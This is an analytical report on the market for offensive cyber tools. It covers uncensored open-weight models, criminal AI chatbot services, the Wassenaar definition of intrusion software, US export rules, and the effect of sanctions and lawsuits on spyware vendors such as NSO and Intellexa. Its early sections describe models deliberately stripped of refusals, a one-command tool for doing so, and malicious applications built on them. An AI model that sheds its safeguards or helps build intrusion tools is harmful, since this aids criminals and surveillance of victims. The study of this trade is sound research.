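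More importantly, Kindo has no crime in the model's history to conceal. Cisco Talos found the model popular among cybercriminals, which makes it a dual-use tool, like Ettercap, but there is no evidence that criminals were its main users before Kindo bought it. The nearest precedent is Rapid7's purchase of Metasploit, another open project that stayed free.

Someone could reasonably object that this is too lenient on WhiteRabbitNeo. A model tuned to help with attacks and seldom refuse is useful to criminals from the day it is released, whatever its author hoped. Tissera's openness made the project visible, but he still could not see or stop what any particular person did with a downloaded copy. The objection is a good one, but it concerns whether people should publish such models at all, and it would apply equally if Kindo had never existed.

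### How many uncensored models there are

WhiteRabbitNeo is one of thousands of uncensored models. Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, for versions whose makers had deliberately removed the trained-in refusals. Between January 2024 and early March 2026 they found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which people make so that a model will run on an ordinary computer. More than a thousand accounts produced originals, but three accounts made 52% of the copies.

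Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025, when a free program reduced the work to a single command. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month. The program's convenience probably explains most of the growth, since the program accounted for over half of new models in early 2026. Uncensored models are typically small. About 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop and far smaller than the strongest models.

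Other counts differ because the researchers drew the boundaries differently. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 uncensored models from Hugging Face and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so removing refusals evidently works only in part. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin and Liao, who also worked on the Malla study, searched for models with some connection to uncensoring and gathered 17,104. They used this pool to identify models that really were uncensored, and according to Garcia and colleagues they found 11,000.

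These figures all count publications, so they don't measure how many people use the models. A model with ten copies may have fewer users than one with a single page. Garcia and colleagues also used an AI model to sort their search results and did not check its accuracy against human judgement, so their totals are best read as approximate.

They came closer to measuring use by searching GitHub for software that relied on uncensored models, and found 1,643 applications. General chatbots made up 37% of these and security tools 16%. They classified 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve lawful or unlawful ends, and the researchers had only the code and its description to judge by. Anyone who judges a remote-access program from its website faces the same limits.

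Deleting copies does little to reduce the supply. Hugging Face no longer carries the profile of an account that had made 936 compressed copies of models, but others like them remain in other accounts and libraries. Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike pose a similar problem, except that a language model running on a laptop needs no server that a hosting company could shut down.

### Candidates from 2026

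Venice.ai is a better example than Kindo of a business that sells uncensored models. It sells access to 144 AI models, including well-known ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and advertises some of the others as uncensored. Venice commissioned an uncensored model rather than buying an existing project. It hired the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models, to tune a model that Mistral had published. Venice reports that the resulting model refuses 2.2% of requests. Its uncensored text model costs as little as 20 cents per million tokens, the word fragments used to measure text.

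The model passed from a hobbyist to Venice, which had commissioned it, and then to the public, who made 73 further versions. Garcia and colleagues found 77 projects on GitHub that used either the model or Venice's service, including at least one clone of WormGPT. A lawful company's product had ended up inside a criminal one. Leaks usually run in that direction, but Venice had published the model openly, so nobody had to get around a restriction to use it.

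New criminal services also appeared during the year. The security firm Trellix described MessiahGPT, which its seller marketed to criminals as an uncensored service for ransomware, phishing and malware (Ticong, 2026, *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*). It cost eight dollars a month, according to Antipov (2026, *ChatGPT для плохих парней*). In September, Sophos found a subscription service called Luciferus on a hacking forum (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). No one has reported either service moving towards lawful customers. MessiahGPT's price is well below what WormGPT's first customers paid, and falling prices leave sellers little profit to spend on lawyers, support staff and proper accounts.

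At the start of December, the Russian security company Positive Technologies reported that sellers on shadow markets were passing off ordinary language models as special hacking tools, according to CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026). Subscriptions typically cost $20 to $50 a month, and experts told Vedomosti that buyers were overpaying for ordinary, safe models. This is laundering in reverse, since the sellers gave a respectable tool a criminal name so they could charge more for it.

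The table below compares the candidates against the earlier criteria. Villager has no row because its own developers released it, so it never passed from one supplier to another.

| Case | New seller | New label | New customers | Origin hidden | Same capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsyncRAT to Cyberspike's suite | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Apparently | Yes |
| WhiteRabbitNeo to Kindo | Yes | Yes, from 2025 | Partly | No | Yes, at the time of sale |
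| Dolphin to Venice.ai | Yes | No | Partly | No | No, a newly commissioned model |
| Gemini to Xanthorox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

Xanthorox scores highest, but the scoring is incomplete. The columns record whether somebody disguised a tool, while the definition also requires a criminal past, which Gemini lacks. Of the four, only Cyberspike's suite began with a tool that criminals favoured, a conventional trojan.

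The researchers who have watched the criminal chatbot market most closely, including Lin and colleagues, Trend Micro and Rapid7, describe no service that a lawful company bought or relaunched for security teams. This is unsurprising for wrappers, because their sellers have so little to offer. The sale of a tuned model would be harder to spot. When Simonovich examined the Mixtral version of WormGPT, he found clues that identified Mistral, the lawful company that made the original model, but not whoever had tuned it. If a security firm quietly bought a criminal's tuned model and put its own name on it, the same kind of test would probably identify the original developer and miss the criminal. The firm's payment records and training data would be better evidence, but outsiders seldom see either.

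## What counts as "intrusion software" under the Wassenaar Arrangement

When export officials decide whether the seller of a hacking tool needs a licence, they start from what the tool does, whereas criminal courts look mainly at the seller's intent. Where the tool came from makes no difference to the licensing decision. For hacking tools, most export officials work from one list, which 42 countries maintain together.

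### A shared list that each country enforces for itself

The list belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to COCOM. Through COCOM, seventeen Western states kept weapons and advanced technology from the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) describes the new body as much looser. It had no stated target countries, its membership was more mixed (Russia and Ukraine both belong), and no member could veto another's sale. China, Israel and Brazil have not joined.

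Members agree on changes by consensus at a meeting each December, and then each puts them into its own law. The European Union generally copies the wording. The United States first consults its agencies and usually its industry, and often rewrites the text, according to Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin in *Cyber-surveillance export control reform in the United States*. Israel's law adopts the list automatically, although Israel is not a member. Exporters need a licence for listed items, but listing does not ban their export.

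The cyber entries date from December 2013 and grew out of the Arab Spring. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts that human-rights groups had sued a French company over equipment it supplied to the Libyan government, while Privacy International and others were pressing Britain to keep intrusion tools from repressive regimes. France and Britain proposed controls on large systems that tap a country's internet backbone, index the traffic and map who is in touch with whom, and on anything that worked with "intrusion software". The proposals surprised the security industry, which objected only after the members had agreed on the text.

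### The definition, clause by clause

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) sets two tests that software must pass to count as intrusion software.

The first condition is that somebody "specially designed or modified" the software so that it hides from monitoring tools or gets past protective countermeasures. Monitoring tools are products that watch a device's behaviour, such as antivirus programs and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques that make it safe to run code, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off part of the system. A program that evades an antivirus scanner only by accident does not meet this condition.

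To meet the second test, the software must then do at least one of two things. It may extract data from the device or change the data on it, as spyware and remote-access trojans do. Or it may modify the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside, as an exploit does. The device can be anything that connects to a network, including a phone or a smart meter.

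The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and hypervisors (programs that run several operating systems on one machine). It also excludes software that protects copyright and software that owners or manufacturers install to track or recover their equipment.

The Wassenaar definition covers a tester's program and a thief's program alike if both hide from antivirus software and copy files, regardless of consent. The Pall Mall definition of spyware, by contrast, depends on whether the phone's owner agreed. The Wassenaar definition also has no numerical threshold. The same chapter of the list controls computers above a speed of 70 "weighted teraflops", so a manufacturer can calculate whether a machine is covered, and the older controls on encryption used the length of the key. Nobody has found a comparable measure for intrusion, so exporters have to argue about design instead.

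### The list controls the launcher

Most readers assume that a controlled-goods list with a definition of intrusion software controls intrusion software. It doesn't. The term appears only inside the descriptions of other items:

- Entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 cover equipment and software that somebody has built or adapted specifically to create intrusion software, deliver it, or command and control it.
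- Entry 4.E.1.c covers technology, meaning technical know-how, for developing intrusion software.
- Entries 4.D.1.a and 4.E.1.a cover the software and know-how for making the items in the first group.

The list therefore covers the console that builds, sends and controls the program on a victim's phone, but not the program itself. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirms this in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022). An unpublished exploit in working form needs no licence under these entries, and neither does information about the discovery of a flaw. BIS also classes programs that run on the victim's device and deliver further intrusion software as intrusion software, so they need no licence under these entries either.

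The cyber entries don't list the finished zero-day exploit a broker sends to a foreign client, but a document explaining how to develop such exploits is controlled technology. The Wassenaar munitions list separately covers software for "military offensive cyber operations", and the American munitions rules may cover military exploits.

The drafters presumably worded the control indirectly because intrusion software ends up on the computers of its victims, who need to send samples abroad for analysis. Controlling the software itself would have made sending those samples a controlled export.

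### What publication removes

A general note at the front of the list exempts two large classes of software, whatever the entries say. The first is software that anyone can buy from stock, at retail and without restriction, and install without substantial help from the supplier. The second is software "in the public domain", which here means software made available without restrictions on its further dissemination. A copyright licence does not count as a restriction, so copyrighted software can qualify. A similar note exempts published technology and basic scientific research.

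American law has the same effect through a different rule, which excludes published software and technology from the export regulations. A researcher who wants to share a delivery tool with a colleague in a controlled country might need a licence to send it privately, but can post it publicly without one, even though that country's intelligence service can then download it too. The rule protects open research and open-source software, but it also means that the most widely used tools are the least controlled.

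Leaked tools are harder to classify because the definition of "in the public domain" does not specify who must release the software. Hacking Team's archive has been on the internet since 2015 and anyone can pass it on, but the company never released it.

### The American proposal of 2015

The EU added the entries to its own list at the end of 2014. On 20 May 2015, BIS proposed an American version that went much further than other countries had, published in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

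Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exemptions. BIS said that the entries covered penetration-testing products and that "technology" included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. The usual exemption for mass-market software would not have applied, and applicants might have had to hand over source code on request. Officials would have refused licences by default for any product with zero-day or rootkit capabilities (a rootkit hides an intruder deep in the operating system).

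BIS received almost 300 comments. Its later summary in the Federal Register, *Information Security Controls* (2021), groups them into three complaints: the entries covered more than their drafters intended, the licensing burden fell on transactions that improve security, and the control on technology could cripple research.

Lichtenbaum and colleagues write, for example, that a researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have had to wait for a licence before warning the company. The victim of a rootkit might have needed one before giving the infected machine to a foreign specialist. Commenters also thought the text covered ordinary programming environments and antivirus programs that update themselves. Symantec and FireEye, two large security vendors, pointed out that defensive products also hook into a system and alter how its code runs.

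Some of these fears were about BIS's own choices to omit exceptions and presume refusal. Others were about the entries on technology and on software that "communicates with" intrusion software, which were in every member's version of the Wassenaar text. BIS published 32 answers to common questions, which prompted more objections. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote to industry groups that the United States would not adopt the entries and would ask the other members to delete them.

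### The amendments of 2017

In talks in December 2016, the other members did not agree to delete the controls. A year later the American delegation, which now included technical experts from the security industry, settled for amendments.

One change narrowed the activities covered. The 2013 text covered products for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it, while the new text covers products for its "command and control". An analyst's tool may exchange data with captured malware to study it, but it does not run a network of infected machines.

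Another change exempted software that only delivers updates, provided the owner or administrator of the receiving system authorises each update and the updated software is not itself an intrusion or delivery tool. The owner's permission matters nowhere else in the Wassenaar cyber entries on dual-use software.

The most important change exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that it gets fixed. Incident response means giving necessary information about an attack to the people responsible for dealing with it. A further note preserves each government's right to check that exporters are not abusing the exemption.

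The exemption for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" depends on who receives the information. Telling Apple about a flaw in the iPhone qualifies, but selling the details to Zerodium would not have. Sending unpublished exploit research to a foreign friend who works on the same problem but cannot repair the product does not qualify either. The exemption covers only technology, so a delivery tool stays on the control list even when one defender sends it to another.

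Hinck noted that the amendments addressed researchers' concerns about sharing information but left the broad definition of intrusion software unchanged. In October 2018 BIS brought the 2017 list into American law, again without the cyber entries.

### The rule of 2021 and its exception

BIS finally adopted the entries in an interim rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, and finished revising it that May. The rule requires a licence for exports to most of the world but waives the requirement in most cases through License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE).

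ACE's terms depend on the country and the type of recipient. American regulations put embargoed countries in Group E and countries of concern in Group D, for reasons such as national security (D:1), nuclear, chemical or missile proliferation (D:2 to D:4), or an American arms embargo (D:5). The table follows *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* as it stood in August 2026 in the eCFR, a continuously updated online edition of the regulations.

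| Recipient | Can an exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country | No |
| Government body in any Group D country | No, apart from some help to police, courts and national incident-response teams in a few friendly countries |
| Private body in a D:1 or D:5 country | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if it is a US subsidiary, bank, insurer or civil health institution |
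| Private body in a country listed only in D:2 to D:4 | Yes |
| Anyone in the remaining countries | Yes |

The favoured private bodies may receive the intrusion-related items, but they may receive the backbone surveillance systems only for disclosure or incident response. "Government" is defined broadly and includes state research institutes, consultants acting for an agency, and utilities or airports in which the state holds a quarter of the votes. Banks are excluded, so as the rule is written, a state-owned bank in China counts as a favoured customer. Israel was in D:2 to D:4 when the rule appeared, so an Israeli company could receive a tool under ACE that an Israeli ministry generally could not.

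BIS gives an example of how easily the exception can stop applying. An American defender agrees to train a corporate partner's incident-response team in a D:1 country, which ACE allows. The partner then invites a few government officials and their technical advisers. If the training releases controlled items to them, the American needs a licence.

Exporters also cannot use ACE, wherever the recipient is, if they know or have reason to know that somebody will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". The Wassenaar definition has no such consent test. Read literally, this limit rules out using ACE to sell spyware even to a friendly police force, since the suspect has not authorised the intrusion. The seller would have to apply for a licence or find another exception. An older American control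 with worldwide reach already covered products for secretly intercepting communications, and where the two controls overlap the stricter one applies.

Many commercial testing tools do not fall under ACE because American rules classify products with certain active encryption or password-cracking functions as encryption items, which have their own exception. In May 2022 BIS added ACE's limit on unauthorised use to that exception, to close what Mondaq's *BIS revises export controls on cybersecurity items used for malicious cyber activity* describes as a loophole.

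### Changes since 2022

The cyber entries have hardly changed since. The EU's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), which incorporates the Wassenaar list of December 2024, shows no change to the entries on intrusion software or to its definition. A small EU amendment added "algorithms" to the examples of technical data, which form part of "technology". In borderline cases, this may make it easier to treat a written method of attack as controlled know-how.

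Members met again in December 2025. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions lasers, cameras, parachutes and seabed survey equipment, but no cyber entry. The resulting list came out the next day, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), which covers export controls. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

Governments are becoming less willing to wait for consensus on export controls. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains that the EU's November 2025 update to the list was the first to include items that the multilateral bodies had not agreed on, such as quantum computers and chip-making equipment. The EU could add hacking tools in the same way, but has not done so.

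### Five products

The list covers Pegasus, which is the kind of product its drafters had in mind. The program on the phone is intrusion software because its makers designed it to avoid detection and it copies data, but the list does not control that program. It controls the customer's system for choosing a phone, infecting it and collecting the results, under 4.A.5 or 4.D.4. Neither general exclusion applies, because NSO does not publish Pegasus or sell it at retail. Israeli law adopts the list, so the sale needs Israel's permission. The list does not address whether Israel should have given permission in particular cases, which is a matter of licensing policy.

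The controls also cover commercial testing frameworks such as Cobalt Strike. Its console generates and commands agents on other people's machines, and the owners' consent does not affect the classification. The retail exclusion does not apply because Fortra sells the product only to buyers it has approved, so it is not on sale "without restriction". Colton Grubbs's LuminosityLink, which anyone could buy, came closer to qualifying, although his volunteer support team would have counted against it. In the United States, a framework with active encryption falls under the encryption entry instead. A consultant who takes the software abroad on a laptop for a job can normally rely on an exception for tools of the trade.

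The free edition of Metasploit does the same work as a commercial framework and is excluded from 4.D.4 only because its developers publish it. Its licence doesn't change this, because copyright terms don't count as restrictions on dissemination. The exclusion doesn't cover a paid edition, or an add-on that a consultant writes and never releases.

Downloadable weights of an uncensored model are also excluded as published, provided anyone can fetch them and pass them on. It is harder to say whether unpublished weights would be controlled. A general model that has lost its refusals will write exploits along with much else, but nobody "specially designed or modified" it for producing intrusion software. A model like WhiteRabbitNeo, whose maker tuned it for attack as well as defence, is closer to the wording, as was the private installation of WormGPT that its creator offered. If a seller supplied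 weights like those privately to a foreign customer, the published exclusion would not apply, and an official would have to decide whether a model that writes exploits on request is software specially designed to generate them. The text was written for programs that assemble a known payload, and it can be read either way. Weights behind an approval form are also uncertain, because the form may be a restriction on dissemination.

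It is unclear whether these entries cover hosted cyber models, such as the ones OpenAI supplies through Daybreak, where the customer gets answers but never holds the weights. BIS says that its regulations do not control services and that running testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, which suggests that the entries do not cover access alone. But the BIS answer concerned an American consultant operating the tool, and the person instructing a hosted model may be abroad.

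The model's answers raise a separate problem. If it sends a foreign user a finished exploit, it has sent intrusion software, which is off the list. If it sends a program for delivering exploits and controlling the infected machines, the file fits 4.D.4. An explanation of how to develop an exploit might be controlled technology, unless it goes to someone who will use it to fix the flaw. One conversation could contain all three, and no exporter will have looked at them before they crossed the border. (Controls written for AI models as such start from the weights, and avoid this difficulty.)

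### Too broad and too narrow

Critics have called the text both too broad and too narrow, and both criticisms have merit. Ruohonen and Kimppa stress how ambiguous the definition is, and no one has directly answered security vendors' complaint that it describes some of their own products. But the entries leave out finished exploits, services and everything published.

The best defence against the complaint that the definition is too broad is that meeting it does not by itself create a licence requirement. An antivirus product that fits the definition needs a licence under these entries only if it also generates, delivers or commands intrusion software. Hinck describes the result as a control on a limited subset of items. A definition based on function also suits export officials, who can examine the product but seldom have private messages like those used to convict Huddleston and Grubbs.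 They can consider purpose later, when they assess the buyer.

The defence is weaker for technology, because 4.E.1.c applies directly to intrusion software as defined, rather than to the tools that launch it. It controls unpublished research on escaping a sandbox as soon as that research amounts to know-how for developing an exploit. BIS says the exemption doesn't cover general sharing of such information among people who aren't responsible for a fix. In the United States, ACE then covers most private recipients, so the remaining burden is largely working out whether it applies, which independent researchers usually have to do without the lawyers a large company has.

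The charge of narrowness is more serious, given how these tools have spread. Brokers like Operation Zero deal in exploits, which the drafters left out of the controls. American export rules also do not cover a firm that keeps its whole system at home and breaks into phones for clients, because it is selling a service. Defenders can fairly reply that a control on exploits would restrict every researcher who sends a vendor proof of a flaw, and that the protests of 2015 showed how badly this goes. But the 2017 amendments already distinguish a vendor who will repair a flaw from a buyer who won't. Members chose to use that distinction only to narrow the controls, though they could have used it to cover the sale of unpublished exploits without restricting disclosure.

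The text also affects licensing less than either side assumes. The definition of intrusion software was the same in 2015 and 2021, and the amendments in between were modest. Yet BIS went from requiring a licence for every country except Canada to waiving it for most of them.

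## What export licences, sanctions and voluntary codes achieved

The Wassenaar list sets out which hacking tools need an export licence, and national officials decide who gets one. Governments have also blacklisted vendors, restricted their own purchases, frozen assets and signed voluntary codes, and WhatsApp sued NSO. The fairest way to judge these measures is to check whether a vendor lost income or behaved differently afterwards, and whether anything else could explain the change.

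### Licensing in Italy, Germany and Greece

Italy first tried to control Hacking Team's exports in the autumn of 2014, before the EU's cyber entries took effect. The trade ministry told the company that it would need permission for each export because of the risk to human rights. Hacking Team's leaked emails show its managers protesting to government contacts that this would ruin the business, and the ministry soon backed down. In 2015, with the entries in force, the ministry gave the company a global licence, a single permission covering 46 countries and valid for three years.

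The ministry withdrew that licence on 31 March 2016, weeks after Giulio Regeni, an Italian student, was tortured and murdered in Cairo. Egypt was a Hacking Team customer, and the Italian press linked the withdrawal to the murder. Hacking Team could still sell within the EU without a licence, and could apply for licences for individual countries outside it. In 2018 the security firm ESET reported new versions of RCS in 14 countries, some of them built as late as October 2017.

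The company was much weaker by then, but it is hard to know how much the licence withdrawal contributed. The leak nine months earlier had exposed its customers and its code, which was reason enough for a police force to buy from someone else. The firm was renamed Memento Labs and kept selling spyware. In 2025 Kaspersky identified its new product, Dante, and the chief executive confirmed that a government customer had been using it.

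Germany's government told parliament that it had licensed no exports of intrusion software since the 2015 rules began. Yet in 2017 somebody used FinSpy, made by the Munich firm FinFisher, against supporters of the Turkish opposition, and the sample dated from after the rules began. On this evidence, three campaign groups and the news site Netzpolitik filed a criminal complaint in 2019. Investigators searched the company's premises in October 2020, prosecutors moved to seize its bank accounts, and by early 2022 FinFisher was insolvent.

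In May 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with exporting without a licence. They allege that the group sold Turkey a system for about €5 million in 2015, used a Bulgarian company to disguise the deal and named the Turkish customs authority as the buyer. If the prosecutors are right, the refusal to license anything did not prevent the sale, but it made the sale a crime, which gave investigators grounds to search offices and pursue the money. The case began with a software sample that outsiders could date. The licensing office had apparently not noticed the sale.

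Greek officials, by contrast, granted a licence. In December 2022 the government acknowledged that it had allowed Intellexa to export Predator to Madagascar, where judicial oversight is weak. Greece has since become the only European country to convict anyone over spyware, though not for that export. On 26 February 2026 a court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, including its founder, Tal Dilian, over the hacking of phones in Greece, according to *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026). They face up to eight years in prison, but the court suspended the sentences pending appeal.

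Nobody has identified who ordered the surveillance. According to a July 2026 report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *"Intellexa" firmasının, casus yazılım programını Yunanistan devleti mercilerine sattığı iddiası*, a lawyer for the victims says Dilian told an Israeli court that he had sold the spyware to Greek state authorities. If so, export controls did not apply to that sale, because an Athens company was selling to its own government. Eight victims have sued Intellexa and people they link to it for €1 million each (The Straits Times, *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages*, 2026).

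### Israel's shorter list

Israel has the most important licensing office in this trade, and in November 2021 it made the largest single cut in approved export destinations. The newspaper Calcalist reported that the defence ministry had reduced the number of countries to which Israeli firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. Most of the remaining countries were Western democracies. Mexico, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all reported users of Pegasus, were no longer on the list.

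This probably cost NSO money. When the company cut about 100 jobs in August 2022, it said it would concentrate on members of NATO, roughly the market the new list had left it. The effect on misuse is less clear. Serbia was not on the list Calcalist published, but Amnesty found Pegasus there in 2025. In October 2026, *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026) reported that researchers had detected it again, with a university rector and a prosecutor among the confirmed and suspected targets. The ministry may make exceptions, old contracts may have continued under the new policy, or the ministry may have changed the list since.

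Israel's defence ministry had already made an exception for Saudi Arabia. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the ministry had declined to renew the kingdom's Pegasus licence in 2020 because of abuses, then renewed it after the crown prince telephoned Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister. A government that uses spyware sales to win allies can overrule even a strict licensing office.

### Choosing where to export from

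A company in the EU applies for an export licence in the member state where it is established, and the licence is valid throughout the Union. A vendor with subsidiaries in several states therefore has some choice of regulator. Atlantic Council's *Markets matter* (2024) describes Intellexa as a "complex web" of holding companies and vendors, and the parts that the United States blacklisted were in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia.

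Dilian had already moved his business once. In 2019 he showed a Forbes journalist a van full of surveillance equipment in Cyprus, where he then worked. The police seized the van, the data-protection authority later fined his company, and the business moved to Athens. NSO lists authorities in Bulgaria and Cyprus, as well as Israel, among those that regulate its exports. According to the prosecutors, FinFisher used Bulgaria to avoid the German export authority. After Israel shortened its list of approved export destinations, some Israeli developers set up in Barcelona.

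Vendors can also move their business to a new legal entity. According to Israeli press reports, an American investment firm bought Candiru, a spyware maker blacklisted along with NSO, in 2025 and moved its staff and assets into a new company. A blacklist applies to the legal entities it names, so a new company is not listed until officials add it.

This is the only part of the trade's history where the word "laundering" seems to fit a vendor fairly well, although it applies to the company's legal identity and not to the tool's origin.

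### What the European figures count

Since September 2021, the EU's dual-use rules (Regulation 2021/821) have required the European Commission to publish a yearly report on applications to export cyber-surveillance items, broken down by item, member state and destination, along with the decisions. The rules also let officials require a licence for unlisted surveillance products if the exporter knows, or officials warn, that a buyer may use them for repression.

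Before that, outsiders had to ask each country for its figures. In 2017 journalists at the Dutch outlet De Correspondent collected answers from 17 member states, which had approved at least 317 exports of surveillance technology in the preceding years and refused 14. Campaigners have cited the approval rate of about 96% as proof that licensing is a rubber stamp.

Licensing may be lax, but a low refusal rate can't establish that. Exporters learn what officials will accept and stop applying for the rest, so a strict office with a clear policy may refuse as few applications as a lax one. The figures also combine intrusion software with other surveillance equipment, such as phone-interception systems. They don't name the exporter, and they omit companies that never applied for a licence, as prosecutors allege of FinFisher. The yearly reports are an improvement because they show destinations.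 But even if refusals rose, we wouldn't know whether the buyers went without or bought the same thing from Israel, because no government collects that information.

### The American blacklist and the American customer

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru on its Entity List. American companies then needed a licence to export anything covered by US export rules to them, and officials would review applications with a "presumption of denial" (Techdirt, *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist*, 2021). In July 2023 the department added four companies from the Intellexa group. The list restricts what a vendor can buy from America, but it does not forbid Americans to buy from the vendor or invest in it.

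NSO's finances quickly worsened. The rating agency Moody's downgraded its debt on 22 November 2021, less than three weeks after the listing, and mentioned both the listing and weak sales. In 2022 the defence contractor L3Harris, Trenchant's parent, discussed buying NSO's technology but gave up after the White House objected. NSO's chief executive told a jury in 2025 that the company had lost about $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. NSO faced punitive damages, which gave him a reason to make it look poor, but he was under oath, and the layoffs and the downgrade are consistent with his testimony.

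It is harder to say how much of this the Entity List caused. Within the same month Israel cut its list and Apple sued NSO, and over the summer newspapers had published the names of people whom Pegasus customers had apparently selected. The downgrade came before Calcalist reported the Israeli cut, which suggests that the American measure was at least one cause. The listing did not stop customers misusing Pegasus. Satter (2026) reported in *Researchers say EU lawmaker who investigated surveillance was hacked by Israeli spyware* that Citizen Lab found someone had used Pegasus at least three times between October 2022 and March 2023 on the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a member of the European Parliament's committee on spyware.

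The purchasing order that President Biden signed in March 2023 bars federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government. An agency therefore has to ask what the vendor's other customers have been doing, and a vendor can improve its chances by cancelling the contracts that create those risks. None of the export rules makes a vendor's sales depend on its other customers' behaviour in this way.

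Paragon, an Israeli firm that sells the spyware Graphite, is the best test of whether vendors respond. It had presented itself as the respectable alternative to NSO, and in September 2024 its American subsidiary won a $2 million contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Within weeks, the government paused the contract to check whether it complied with the order. In January 2025 WhatsApp said that about 90 of its users, some of them in Italy, had been targeted with Paragon's spyware. Paragon then ended its Italian contracts, and later said that the Italian authorities had refused its help in finding out whether anyone had used Graphite against a journalist.

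Few vendors have dropped a Western government over suspected misuse. Paragon had a strong commercial reason to do so, since an American fund had just agreed to buy the company and its American contract was still on hold. The order therefore probably influenced the decision, though Paragon has never said so and embarrassment alone might have been enough. Italy's parliamentary oversight committee found the surveillance of the activists lawful, which the activists dispute. The US government lifted the pause in August 2025, so the order delayed the contract by about ten months.

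American investors have meanwhile moved into the spyware industry. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2025) counted 31 American investors in spyware firms, up from 11 a year before. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors had bought control of the company. NSO was still on the blacklist in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

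### Sanctions on Intellexa

Treasury sanctions go further than the Entity List. They freeze a target's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it, and foreign banks tend to comply to avoid trouble with the Treasury. In March 2024 the department sanctioned Dilian, his associate Sara Hamou and five companies in the Intellexa group, its first sanctions against a commercial spyware vendor. It added five more people and another company that September.

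Recorded Future, which tracks the servers that deliver Predator, saw activity drop after the first round of sanctions and the publicity around it. Later in 2024 new servers appeared, with changes that made customers harder to identify. In December 2025 Google said Intellexa was still finding or buying new zero-days and selling to customers in several countries. The sanctions seem to have set Intellexa back some months and made it pay to rebuild. Its income is unknown, so the financial damage may be greater than the server activity suggests.

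On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed Hamou and two others from the list. It said they had petitioned for removal and shown that they were separating themselves from Intellexa. The removals could count as a success, since sanctions are supposed to end when people change their conduct, but the Treasury did not publish the evidence, and two months later the Greek court convicted four people linked to the company. Dilian and the companies stayed on the list.

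### WhatsApp v. NSO

WhatsApp's lawsuit produced more public evidence about NSO than any regulator has. In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices, and WhatsApp sued that October. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton in California ruled that NSO had broken federal and state computer-crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages.

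Hamilton then found the jury's punitive award excessive and cut it to nine times the compensation, about $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). An NSO executive had told the jury that European customers typically paid about $7 million to be able to infect 15 devices at a time. After six years of litigation, the damages were less than the typical price of one such contract.

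The injunction Hamilton issued the same day was the more serious threat to NSO. It bars the company from developing, selling or using any technology that interacts with WhatsApp, or creating accounts there, without permission, and orders it to destroy the code it already has. NSO had argued that such an order could put it out of business. WhatsApp has billions of users, and spyware vendors value being able to reach a target's phone with an unsolicited message.

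In June 2026 WhatsApp asked the court to hold NSO in contempt. A Meta investigator had attributed 23 new accounts and several malicious links to NSO, based on patterns of registration, device information and connections to servers that NSO was known to control. WhatsApp would not disclose the details, because NSO could use them to avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton refused the request, ruling that WhatsApp had not proved by "clear and convincing evidence" that NSO had disobeyed the court. In her view WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding so much. *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) stresses that Hamilton did not find that NSO had obeyed.

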